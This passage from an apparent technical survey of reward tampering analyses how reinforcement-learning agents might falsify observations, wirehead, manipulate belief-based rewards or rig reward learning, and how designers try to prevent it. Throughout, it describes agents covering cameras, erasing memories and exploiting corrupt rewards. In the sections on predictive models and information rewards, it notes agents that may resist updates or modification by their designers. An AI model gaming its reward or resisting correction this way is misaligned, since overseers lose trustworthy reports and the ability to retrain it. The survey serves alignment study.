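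A badly placed threshold can make the agent tamper with its observations again, even at the usual penalty of 0.1. When p = 0.85 and the agent gets a reward of 1 for being at least 80% sure that a diamond is on the tray, it earns 0.9 by opening the left-hand drawer and covering the camera. If it leaves the lens clear, it earns 0.85, or 0.8 if it scans first. It covers the camera because an accurate picture might show that the tray is empty.

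Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, which would encourage the agent to reveal whether it is. The two-drawer example supports this if "clear" is defined strictly enough. With a threshold of 0.99 and p = 0.85, an agent that covers the camera remains too uncertain to receive the task reward and still incurs the penalty for using the tape.

Information can also improve the agent's choices, and this benefit may outweigh the incentive a concave reward gives to avoid information. At p = 0.5 and with the reward √b, scanning earns 0.8 after subtracting the penalty for the scan, while covering the camera earns about 0.61. An ordinary state-based agent values the scan only because the information improves its choices.

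Engineers sometimes choose the shape of the reward deliberately. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) describes controllers that gather information and controllers that protect privacy. Using the distance between the belief and a uniform distribution as the reward favors certainty, and negating it favors uncertainty. Molloy notes that most rewards that are highest at the greatest uncertainty are concave. Earlier work showed that a convex reward gives a convex value function, so the preference for information extends from a single step to the total over many steps. *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (2019) proves the corresponding result for a team of agents following any policy.

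 The proof in *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* assumes a finite number of steps.

### Tampering with beliefs

An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs might try to change those beliefs directly, which Everitt and colleagues call *belief tampering*. They ask whether such an agent would want something like the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would let people believe their lives were going perfectly.

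Whether the agent prefers manipulation depends on whose belief the reward uses. If the two-drawer agent tapes up the picture and then erases its memory of the tape, it will become certain of success. When the reward is computed from this later belief, the plan earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 at any p, which at p = 0.3 is more than the 0.8 for scanning. Forgetting gained the agent nothing under the state-based reward, but here it earns as much as covering the camera did under the sensor-based reward.

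Everitt and colleagues' agents avoid this because they judge each plan by their present beliefs about future states. Before taping up the picture, the agent assigns probability 0.7 to a diamond being on the tray. The picture would later make the agent certain, but it would not change what is on the tray, so the plan is worth 0.6. To create an incentive for belief tampering, a designer would have to replace the predicted states in the calculation with the agent's predicted beliefs.

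As a human parallel, Hibbard writes that he avoids becoming addicted to methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him caring about his health and family. He judges that future by his current values, so he considers it bad even if he would be content as an addict.

A causal influence diagram by Everitt and colleagues supports the same conclusion about memory. In the diagram, the agent can alter the information that its later self will have. That information affects the reward only through the agent's later action, so the agent's only reason to alter its memory is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues point out that the diagram covers many kinds of belief tampering but not all.

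Something that looks like belief tampering does happen in practice. Some systems train a policy inside a learned model of the world, and the policy learns behaviour that scores well there because the model is wrong. Everitt and colleagues reconcile this with their claim by distinguishing two agents. The first, the policy and the model together, has no incentive to falsify the model. The second, the part that searches for a policy, treats the model as its environment and may exploit it. They expect the damage to be limited, since the resulting behaviour usually fails in the real world. This is the same kind of reassurance as Hibbard's hair dryer example, and it is weakest when the model is wrong only about the measurement.

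### Changes to the predictive model

Everitt and colleagues call the part of the agent that forecasts observations its *predictive model*. The model summarises the past in a belief state, which may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function takes this belief state as input. An agent that keeps learning will also change its predictive model for ordinary reasons.

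Two models can represent the same belief differently. For example, one model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes these numbers as input would encourage opposite behaviour after a switch between the models, even though nothing in the world had changed.

Suppose the two-drawer agent's belief state is a pair of numbers, the probability that there is a diamond on the tray and the probability that there isn't, and its reward equals the first number. A software update then reverses the order of the pair, but the reward still equals the first number. The updated agent represents an empty tray as (1, 0) and receives a reward of 1 for it, so it leaves the tray empty.

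The agent's response to such an update depends on how it plans. One kind of agent takes into account that its later self will act on the new model. At p = 0.5, it expects 0.8 without the update and, by its present model, 0 with it, so it would give up almost 0.8 to prevent the update. This illustrates Claim 8 of Everitt and colleagues, that such an agent *may* have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. The agent is protected against accidents, but it could also resist further training that its designers wanted.

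The other design plans as if its present model would choose all its later actions. It expects 0.8 with or without the update, so it has no reason to prevent or cause the update. According to Claim 9, such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. Its designers can update it freely, but it has no incentive to protect the task from a bad update. After the reversal, it would leave the tray empty, like the other agent.

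Both claims assume a fixed reward function. Otherwise, the first agent could accept the update and change the reward function to read the second number. They also assume that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that neither the model nor its belief states directly affect the outside world. If an engineer inspected the belief states and switched the agent off when they looked worrying, the model would no longer be private, and the agent could gain by changing what the engineer saw. The second design also needs the agent not to expect its later selves to learn something about the world from the new model. Its designers can have it assume that those later selves will learn nothing from it.

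### Reading the belief state

Under Claim 9, the agent has no incentive to change the model. But Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve observation tampering only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the task is complete. If it cannot, the agent may be able to earn reward by entering belief states that the reward function wrongly counts as task completion.

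The gridworld agent will probably represent both the fake diamonds on its lens and the real ones on the floor, since it needs both to predict what it will see. Its belief state need not label which are which. A reward function that picked out the wrong part of that state would reward the agent for fake diamonds, even though the agent was never deceived about them. This is close to the problem that belief-based reward was meant to remove, except that the error comes from misreading the agent's beliefs rather than from a false image.

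An agent that doesn't tamper with its model at least keeps a stable relation between the world and its belief states, so people can in principle interpret those states. Everitt and colleagues suggest that if training changes how the agent represents things, people could keep training the reward function alongside the agent.

The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. Keeping track of something that no future observation could reveal doesn't help a model predict observations, so training on prediction alone doesn't encourage it. In the gridworld, the agent can clear its lens, so the real diamonds still affect what it may see later. But in the two-drawer example, suppose the tape is permanent and the agent has no other view of the tray. The camera will show a diamond from then on whether the tray is full or empty, so a model trained only on prediction could stop representing the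 tray.

### Rewarding the whole history

A designer could compute the reward from the full record of actions and observations instead of from the agent's belief state. The agent derives its belief state from that record, so the belief state cannot contain any information that the record lacks. A reward computed from the record can therefore specify any task that a reward computed from the belief state can.

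As mentioned earlier, Claim 7 of Everitt and colleagues says that a reward computed from the agent's beliefs can avoid the tampering problem if it is given only while the agent follows a fixed policy that reliably does the task. For the two-drawer agent, the reward could be 1 if the agent scans, opens the drawer that the scan indicates and leaves the tape alone. The agent then gets 0.9 by following this policy and can't get more by doing anything else. The rule doesn't use the camera's report, so the agent has no reason to falsify it.

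The designer has to solve the task before writing this rule, and the rule is also rigid. At p = 0.05, opening the right-hand drawer without scanning succeeds 95% of the time and avoids the penalty for scanning, but the rule still makes the agent scan and follow the result, which succeeds only 90% of the time. In a random or unknown environment, a policy that reliably does the task may exist only if the observations are informative enough to guide it.

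A practical reward function would reward success without specifying how the agent should achieve it. A history-based reward function would have to infer what was on the tray from the agent's actions and observations, and take into account that a picture of a diamond is not evidence of a diamond once the agent has used the tape. The belief-based design gets this inference from the agent's model, whereas someone has to supply it for the history-based design. A history-based reward also gives no protection against reward function tampering, because the original function cannot penalise the agent once it has been replaced. Everitt and colleagues leave the question of which design is easier to build to experiments, and think that the best reward functions might use both.

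### Rewards from inside language models

Researchers can try rewards of this kind on language models because they can read a model's probabilities and internal activity directly. The simplest version rewards a model for being confident. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that train models on reasoning problems without an answer key. Some reward the model when its probabilities for each next word are far from uniform. Others have the model answer a question many times and reward answers that agree with the majority.

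All these methods sharpen the model's existing preferences. He et al. find that performance rises and then collapses with each method, and that when this happens depends on the model's starting beliefs rather than on engineering choices. Training helps as long as the model's confidence correlates with correctness. Training on small sets of problems avoids the collapse, even when all the model's initial preferences are wrong.

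Rewarding a Bayesian agent for certainty gives it a reason to look for evidence, since only evidence can change its beliefs. But training a neural network on the same reward can make it more confident without new evidence, so a model that starts out 60% sure of a wrong answer can end up certain of it. This resembles belief tampering, although the model need not have planned it.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse to these mistaken beliefs. Models trained on their own majority votes improved at first and then deteriorated quickly. The votes had been growing less accurate before the sharp decline, and each round of training reinforced the errors. When the experimenters masked the wrong votes, performance stayed stable. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) similarly criticizes using confidence as the sole reward because this assumes the signal will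 stay useful as the model changes, and it proposes a method that uses the signal selectively.

Another approach ties the belief to a known fact. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small language models to play Twenty Questions, with a reward for each question that raised the probability the model gave to the secret word. The belief part of the reward is

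λ × max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0)

where bₜ is that probability after question t and λ sets the weight. The larger of the two trained models, with 4 billion parameters, found the word in about 34% of games. The same model found it in 24% when its reward depended only on the result of each game, and in 13% before reinforcement learning.

Here the model earns no reward for confidence in a wrong word, but the method works only when the trainers know the right one. Weights (λ) of 0.05 and 0.1 worked best, and heavier weights made training worse. Auzina and colleagues chose not to penalise falls in belief, which could let a model collect the same reward twice if its belief in the right word rose from 0.1 to 0.4, fell back and rose again. A penalty for taking more turns discourages this.

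A third approach reads the belief from a model that training does not change. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false statements by the language model Gemma 3 12B using *probes*, small classifiers that detect a concept in a network's internal activity. A stronger model with web search first labelled claims as supported or false, and the probes learned to reproduce its labels. When a probe flagged a claim as doubtful, the model under training had to maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections. The overall reward also depended on whether the response was legible and on topic.

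During training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained could not earn more by changing how it represented truth and falsehood. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly takes its reward from a probe on a separate judge model. Both methods base the reward on stable belief states, but those belief states belong to another model. The trained model can still affect them through what it writes, and it would gain from any text that the frozen model mistook for a good correction.

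The complete system of Prasad and colleagues made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any revision. The other 48 came from having it revise its answers while the probes monitored them, and from using the probes to choose the best of 32 attempted revisions.

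## Rewards for information itself

Rewarding confidence can backfire, so a designer might instead reward an agent for what it learns, on the theory that an agent cannot learn anything from observations it has faked. Ring and Orseau examine two agents of this general kind, both with access to the delusion box.

### Predicting and knowing

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent tries to make as many correct predictions as it can over a fixed number of future steps. Its utility at each step, given the history h of actions and observations, is

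u(h) = 1 if the agent predicts its next observation correctly, 0 otherwise

It might predict by Solomonoff induction, which gives shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does.

The argument that this agent will use the box depends on counting its errors. If there are two possible observations, the agent predicts the one with more weight, so each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight. An agent in an environment with prior probability ρ(q) therefore makes at most about −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it can predict that environment perfectly. But it can stop making errors much sooner if it only has to learn that a delusion box exists. Suppose environments with a box have a combined prior of 1/16 and the true one has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent needs about 4 errors to learn that there is a box and about 1,000 to learn everything else. After the fourth error, it can set the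 box to show the same picture forever.

Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic, so an agent that never used the box would also stop making errors eventually. Using the box prevents about 996 errors in this example, but an agent that had already learned to predict its surroundings would gain nothing from it. In a world with real randomness, an agent without the box would never stop making errors, so the incentive to use it would remain.

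The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the environments consistent with the history. The agent tries to make this total as small as possible a fixed number of steps ahead, which means ruling out as many environments as it can. If it overwrites its observations, every environment with a box would produce the same ones. It can't rule out any of those environments, so ρ(h) stays at 1/16 or above. By observing the inner environment it can bring ρ(h) down towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

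Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". Their argument covers an optimal agent that already knows how its environment works but still gets its utility from what the history rules out. They again expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Either agent might still use the box for harmless changes that lose no information, such as swapping black and white in every picture.

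The two-drawer example shows the same contrast. Suppose one agent receives 1 for correctly predicting the camera's picture, and another receives 1 for each bit of information it gains about which drawer held the diamond. Information here means a fall in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when the two drawers are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain. The table shows each agent's expected reward after costs.

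| p | Prediction, best with a clear lens | Prediction, covered lens | Information, clear lens | Information, covered lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | **0.9** | **1.0** | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | **0.9** | **0.88** | −0.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | **0.9** | **0.61** | −0.1 |
| 0.05 | **0.95** | 0.9 | **0.29** | −0.1 |

The rewards for prediction are the same as under the sensor-based reward, and the agent covers the camera at the same values of p. The second agent never covers the camera, because it would learn nothing from the picture.

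### The dark room

Neuroscientists and philosophers have had a similar argument about animals. According to the *free-energy principle*, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act to keep their sensory input unsurprising. The surprise of an input s under a model m is −log p(s | m), which is high when the model gives s a low probability. Critics object that an animal trying to avoid surprise would find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark debate this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), which is written as a conversation.

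Friston replies that a dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the input itself, whereas an organism minimises H(s | m), its average surprise relative to its own model. The model includes expectations that evolution has built into the organism's body and brain. An animal that expects a varied world will find a dark room surprising and leave. Animals that evolved to live in caves do not find the dark surprising.

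Thornton worries that almost any behaviour minimises surprise under some model. He imagines several robots that film football matches and calculate probabilities in different ways. One expects to see nothing but blobs of colour, so when it sees a pink blob it does nothing. Another expects a checked texture and wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark is not convinced that this explains every important feature of a mind.

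A designer could copy evolution by giving an artificial agent fixed expectations of a lively world. This would keep the agent out of a dark room, but it could still meet those expectations by using a delusion box to show itself lively pictures, such as a recording of a football match. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an aversion to low blood sugar as an example of an expectation that an animal might inherit. An animal that met this expectation with false signals would starve, but an artificial agent might face no such penalty.

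### The noisy television

Engineers often want an agent to seek out surprises. If a task gives reward only rarely, an agent may never come across any, so they add a *curiosity bonus* for observations that it predicts badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the bonus

r = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

where x is an observation, a is an action and φ(x) is a compressed description of the observation. As the agent's predictions improve, the bonus for familiar places falls and the agent moves on. Burda and colleagues trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, mostly video games. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, even though it never received the score. The agents learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In a few games,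 such as *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random ones.

Burda and colleagues also built a maze of nine rooms, with the agent in the first and a reward in the last. Agents without the bonus never found the reward, while agents with it usually learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the reward consistently.

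The television keeps rewarding the agent because practice cannot make a random event predictable. If the television has eight equally likely channels, each change of channel produces log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, even for an agent that knows exactly how the television works. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor model or a partial view of the world can have the same effect without true randomness.

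A reward for knowledge avoids this trap. An agent's average surprise at its next observation has two parts:

average surprise = expected information gain + average noise

The agent's uncertainty about its next observation has two parts. The first is how much the observation will teach the agent about which environment it is in. The second is the randomness that would remain if the agent already knew. For the familiar television, the first part is 0 and the second is 3 bits. A reward for prediction error includes both parts, whereas a reward for information gain includes only the first.

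An agent that keeps changing the television channel sees exactly what is on the screen, so it has not tampered with its observations, but those observations can still be useless for learning about the maze.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent is also attracted to noise. Every random observation rules out the environments that would have produced a different one, which lowers ρ(h). This doesn't affect their argument, because the box runs a deterministic program the agent wrote. If the box had a random number generator, the agent could keep lowering ρ(h) by watching its output.

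*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared agents that value improbable observations with an agent that values information gain, in a maze where one square dispensed a reward at random. The agents that valued improbable observations stayed at that square once they found it, because its payouts were the only thing they still could not predict. The agent that valued information gain had nothing more to learn there and wandered at random. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, who designed that agent, show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) that it does not treat noise as information.

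Practical systems can approximate this by estimating how much of the prediction error is noise and subtracting that amount from the bonus. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested the method in a gridworld where one action filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. When this action was available, an agent rewarded for its whole prediction error visited far fewer places, but an agent with the noise estimate subtracted from its bonus was almost unaffected.

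### Rewards for certainty about hidden facts

In many applications, the designer knows which hidden facts the agent should find out. In 2010, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, introduced the ρPOMDP, in which the reward can be any function of the agent's belief state. One of their examples is

ρ(b) = log₂ |S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

where |S| is the number of possible states. This reward is 0 when the agent thinks all states equally likely and highest when it is certain of one. In the two-drawer example at p = 0.5, it is 0 before the scan and about 0.53 afterwards. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.53 to scan, even if it were never going to open a drawer. Because the function is convex, free information can never lower the expected reward.

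An ordinary POMDP can often reward information gathering indirectly, for example by rewarding a diagnostic program for a correct final diagnosis. But surveillance never ends, so there may be no final answer to reward. Araya-López and colleagues also describe a search for a hidden object, in which the agent can work out where the object is without seeing it, by looking everywhere else. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot reflect this success. They acknowledge the objection that information is always a means to something else, but reply that designers sometimes want to separate gathering information from using it.

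A reward for being certain also gives the agent a reason to make the world easier to know. A guard robot rewarded for knowing where everyone is could watch the corridors, or it could lock everyone in one room. If the designer instead rewards each fall in uncertainty without penalizing each rise, the two-drawer agent could shuffle the drawers and scan again for another reward.

*Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) shows that a reward for correctly guessing a hidden variable can approximate a reward for low entropy. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent instead predicts its own next observation. Covering the camera makes that observation easy to predict but does not help an agent guess which drawer held the diamond. However, scoring the guess requires the correct answer, which a simulator can supply. In the real world, the answer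 has to come from another measurement, which the agent may be able to affect.

### When seeking information loses it

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an environment in which several common exploration rewards lead an agent to learn less than it could. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off the machine's display. Play mode keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with digits and colours according to a partly random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

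Inspection is more informative than play in the sense that an agent that has inspected can write a fictional record of play with the same probabilities as a real one, by simulating the display and copying the alarm's behaviour. An agent that has played cannot simulate the inspection result in the same way, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. Any method of guessing the result will therefore be wrong at least half the time in some possible world.

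| Reward | What it pays for | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus | Rarely seen observations | Play, if scored over at least 64 steps |
| Prediction error | Improbable observations | Play |
| Empowerment | Influence over a future observation | Play |
| Information gain, discounted | Reduced uncertainty, sooner rather than later | Inspect |
| Information gain, undiscounted total | Reduced uncertainty, whenever it comes | Either |

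The tie in the last row arises because an agent that plays will also learn about the alarm by waiting. Under Viteri and colleagues' prior, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and its average uncertainty falls towards zero in either mode, so the undiscounted total is 2 bits in both. Viteri and colleagues prove that this failure cannot happen if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each of them nonzero probability. In that case, the undiscounted total rewards every real improvement in exploration.

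Small changes to the reward can change what an agent prefers, even with finitely many worlds. Suppose an agent can learn the results of four coin tosses all at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, so an agent rewarded for information gain prefers the first. Another reward adds up how far each of the agent's probabilities moves. Learning everything at once moves the probability of the true outcome from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a total of 1.875. Learning one toss at a time gives 1 per toss, or 3 in total, so an agent with this reward prefers the second option, although it learns less.

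Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always ranks a more informative policy above a less informative one, but no general algorithm can calculate it.

### No stake in the task

An agent rewarded for information may keep its camera clear and still be useless for finding diamonds. In the two-drawer example, the agent learns from the picture where the diamond was, no matter which drawer it opens. It is therefore indifferent between the drawers, even if one is much more likely to hold the diamond. It never pays for a scan, because it will get the same information from the camera later.

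Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents this independence as an advantage, since the agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its whole world. In one of the mazes that Aslanides and colleagues built, the information-gain agent found the reward dispenser early, ignored it and went on to discover more than 90% of the maze. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) notes that two tests can yield equal information even if only one affects any goal the agent could achieve.

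Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as intended. But people usually build agents to do something other than learn. A knowledge-seeking agent would also try to prevent modifications that would make it worse at learning.

A designer could combine the two aims by adding an information bonus to a task reward. If the two-drawer agent received the sensor-based reward plus 0.15 for each bit it learned about the diamond's location, it would leave the camera uncovered at every value of p. At p = 0.3, for example, it would earn about 0.93 by scanning and 0.9 by covering the camera. But if the agent already knew that both drawers were empty, it would cover the camera, because that would still earn 0.9, while an accurate picture would earn no task reward and no information bonus.

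## Learning the goal from feedback the agent can influence

A designer could have the agent learn what people want, treating reward as evidence about an unknown goal, rather than add an information bonus to a fixed task. An agent gains nothing by spoiling evidence that it uses only to choose better actions, so this design could remove the incentive to tamper. It does so only if the agent can tell good evidence from bad and its own actions cannot change the goal it is supposed to learn.

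### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add one element to an MDP. This is a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in each state s into the reward that the agent observes there:

observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s))

In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C turns any true reward in the shower into an observed reward of 1 and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged. The sensor gives the same false reading on every visit to the shower, so the error doesn't average out as random noise would. The robot knows neither C nor the true rewards, and its *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew both would.

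If the robot has to allow for every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, any policy it follows has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. The shower may be bad despite its high observed reward, but baking cakes may be bad too, and the robot has no way to find out. Everitt and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" theorem. It holds because observed rewards carry no information about true ones unless the corruption function is restricted in some way.

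The problem is much easier if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward. One agent maximises observed reward, and another maximises expected true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence. In some sets of environments that meet these conditions, both agents still have a worst-case long-run regret of 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 100 states, this regret is 0.99.

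The second agent has no reason to falsify its reward, but it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reading. It therefore favours whichever observed value it believes best indicates high true reward, and a corrupt state may show that value. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show how often this would happen.

*Decoupled feedback* lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt.

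| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | The states are worth 0 and 1 | The states are worth 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both states gave false reports, which the agent knows is impossible. More generally, the agent's average regret falls to zero if it can observe the reward of every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q observations, a majority vote gives the right answer. For example, if up to three states may be corrupt (q = 3), at least four of seven observations from different states are true.

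The result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it asks about. This assumption fits faulty sensors, but not a supervisor who misjudges the shower wherever the robot is when it asks, because all the reports would then give the same wrong answer.

Everitt and colleagues think that careful laboratory evaluations and stories about human values could meet the conditions, since both can describe states far from the agent's own. Inverse reinforcement learning does less well because a person's action mainly gives information about nearby states. Suppose an agent misperceives what a person does in one room, so that she always seems to choose to stay there. If the agent considers such an error less likely than a real preference, and cannot observe her choice from anywhere else, it will conclude that she likes the room and will stay there itself.

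When cross-checking is impossible, an agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among states with high observed reward. Everitt and colleagues tested a form of this approach, called quantilization, on a grid with several goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, received an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. An agent that settled on a random tile among those showing at least 0.8 received about the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. This works only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

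### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) restricts the agent's actions instead of enriching its feedback. An evaluator with an unknown utility function u looks at the state s and gives an honest reward u(s). The agent receives this reward through a sensor that it may have altered.

The agent has two ways to predict its reward. B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s, taking any tampering into account. C(r | s) is the probability that an honest evaluator would give r in state s, according to the agent's beliefs C(u) about the utility function u. The agent updates its beliefs about u as if the reward it observed were honest.

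Without a further restriction, this agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner. Suppose it is playing chess and assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values a loss at −1, and 1/3 to another that values a loss at +1. Both value a neutral position at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and tamper with its sensor so that it reports 1. Only the second utility function assigns 1 to a loss, so the agent would then be certain that this function is correct and count the loss as a success. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to a neutral position, which it values at 0.

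Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action only if the two predictions agree, B(r | s) = C(r | s), for every reward and every state that might result. In the chess example, the agent predicts that the altered sensor will report 1 with certainty, whereas an honest evaluator would give 1 with probability 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Under any permitted action, the agent's expected later belief equals its present one:

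Σᵣ B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) C(u | s, r) = C(u)

Losing on purpose is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose. It can still learn from the reward it receives. In Everitt and Hutter's example, you should learn that there is milk in the fridge from seeing it, not from deciding to look.

A Bayesian agent that remembers its actions satisfies this equation automatically, as shown earlier. The unrestricted chess agent violates the equation because it correctly predicts the false reading but then treats it as true.

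The designer does not have to list the forbidden actions or find the agent's representation of its sensors, but does have to ensure that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is intact. In a toy model with ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states with intact sensors were enough to work out C from B. The ordinary agent always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward, while the restricted agent chose among permitted actions, which left the sensor intact under most settings.

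The rule still allows some tampering. In a neutral chess position, for example, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test, although the agent would gain nothing by breaking it. The proof also covers only one action followed by one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open the problem of longer sequences, in which an agent might influence what it learns over many steps.

### When the agent can choose what it learns

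Agents that continue learning their goal while pursuing it do face such sequences. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so that goal yields a reward of 10, while the other yields 1. What kind of learning this is depends on what the child knows about the parents:

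- If the parents are certain to agree, but the child does not know on what, learning is *uninfluenceable*. The answer reveals a fact that was settled in advance.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, learning is *unriggable* but can be influenced. The child expects the same mixture of goals whichever parent it asks, but when the parents disagree, its choice of parent decides the goal.
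- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", learning is *riggable*. The child can pick its goal by picking a parent.

A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same under every policy. It is uninfluenceable if the probabilities of the different reward functions depend only on facts about the environment, which the agent discovers but does not determine.

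A riggable agent may choose an action that is worse under every goal it could have. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever goal is correct.

| Action | Reward if the goal is banking | Reward if the goal is medicine | Goal learned | Reward the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | **9** |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both of the middle columns, but the agent asks the mother because it compares 9 under one goal with 1 under the other. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards leads an optimal agent to do so.

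An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal, so that it earns the reward when its opponent wins. Its goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal.

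Armstrong and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning on a small grid to show the effects. Money lies one step north of the start and is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each goal a probability of one half. The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct.

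| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward it counts | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

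In the first row, the agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids a question whose answer would lower its reward. The agent in the last column always pursues the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother, even if it never goes. It therefore has no reason to ask a pointless question or avoid an unwelcome answer.

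This *counterfactual* method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the function itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its instructions refer instead to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on. However, the method requires people to settle much more in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

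### Direct learning and the incentive to interrogate

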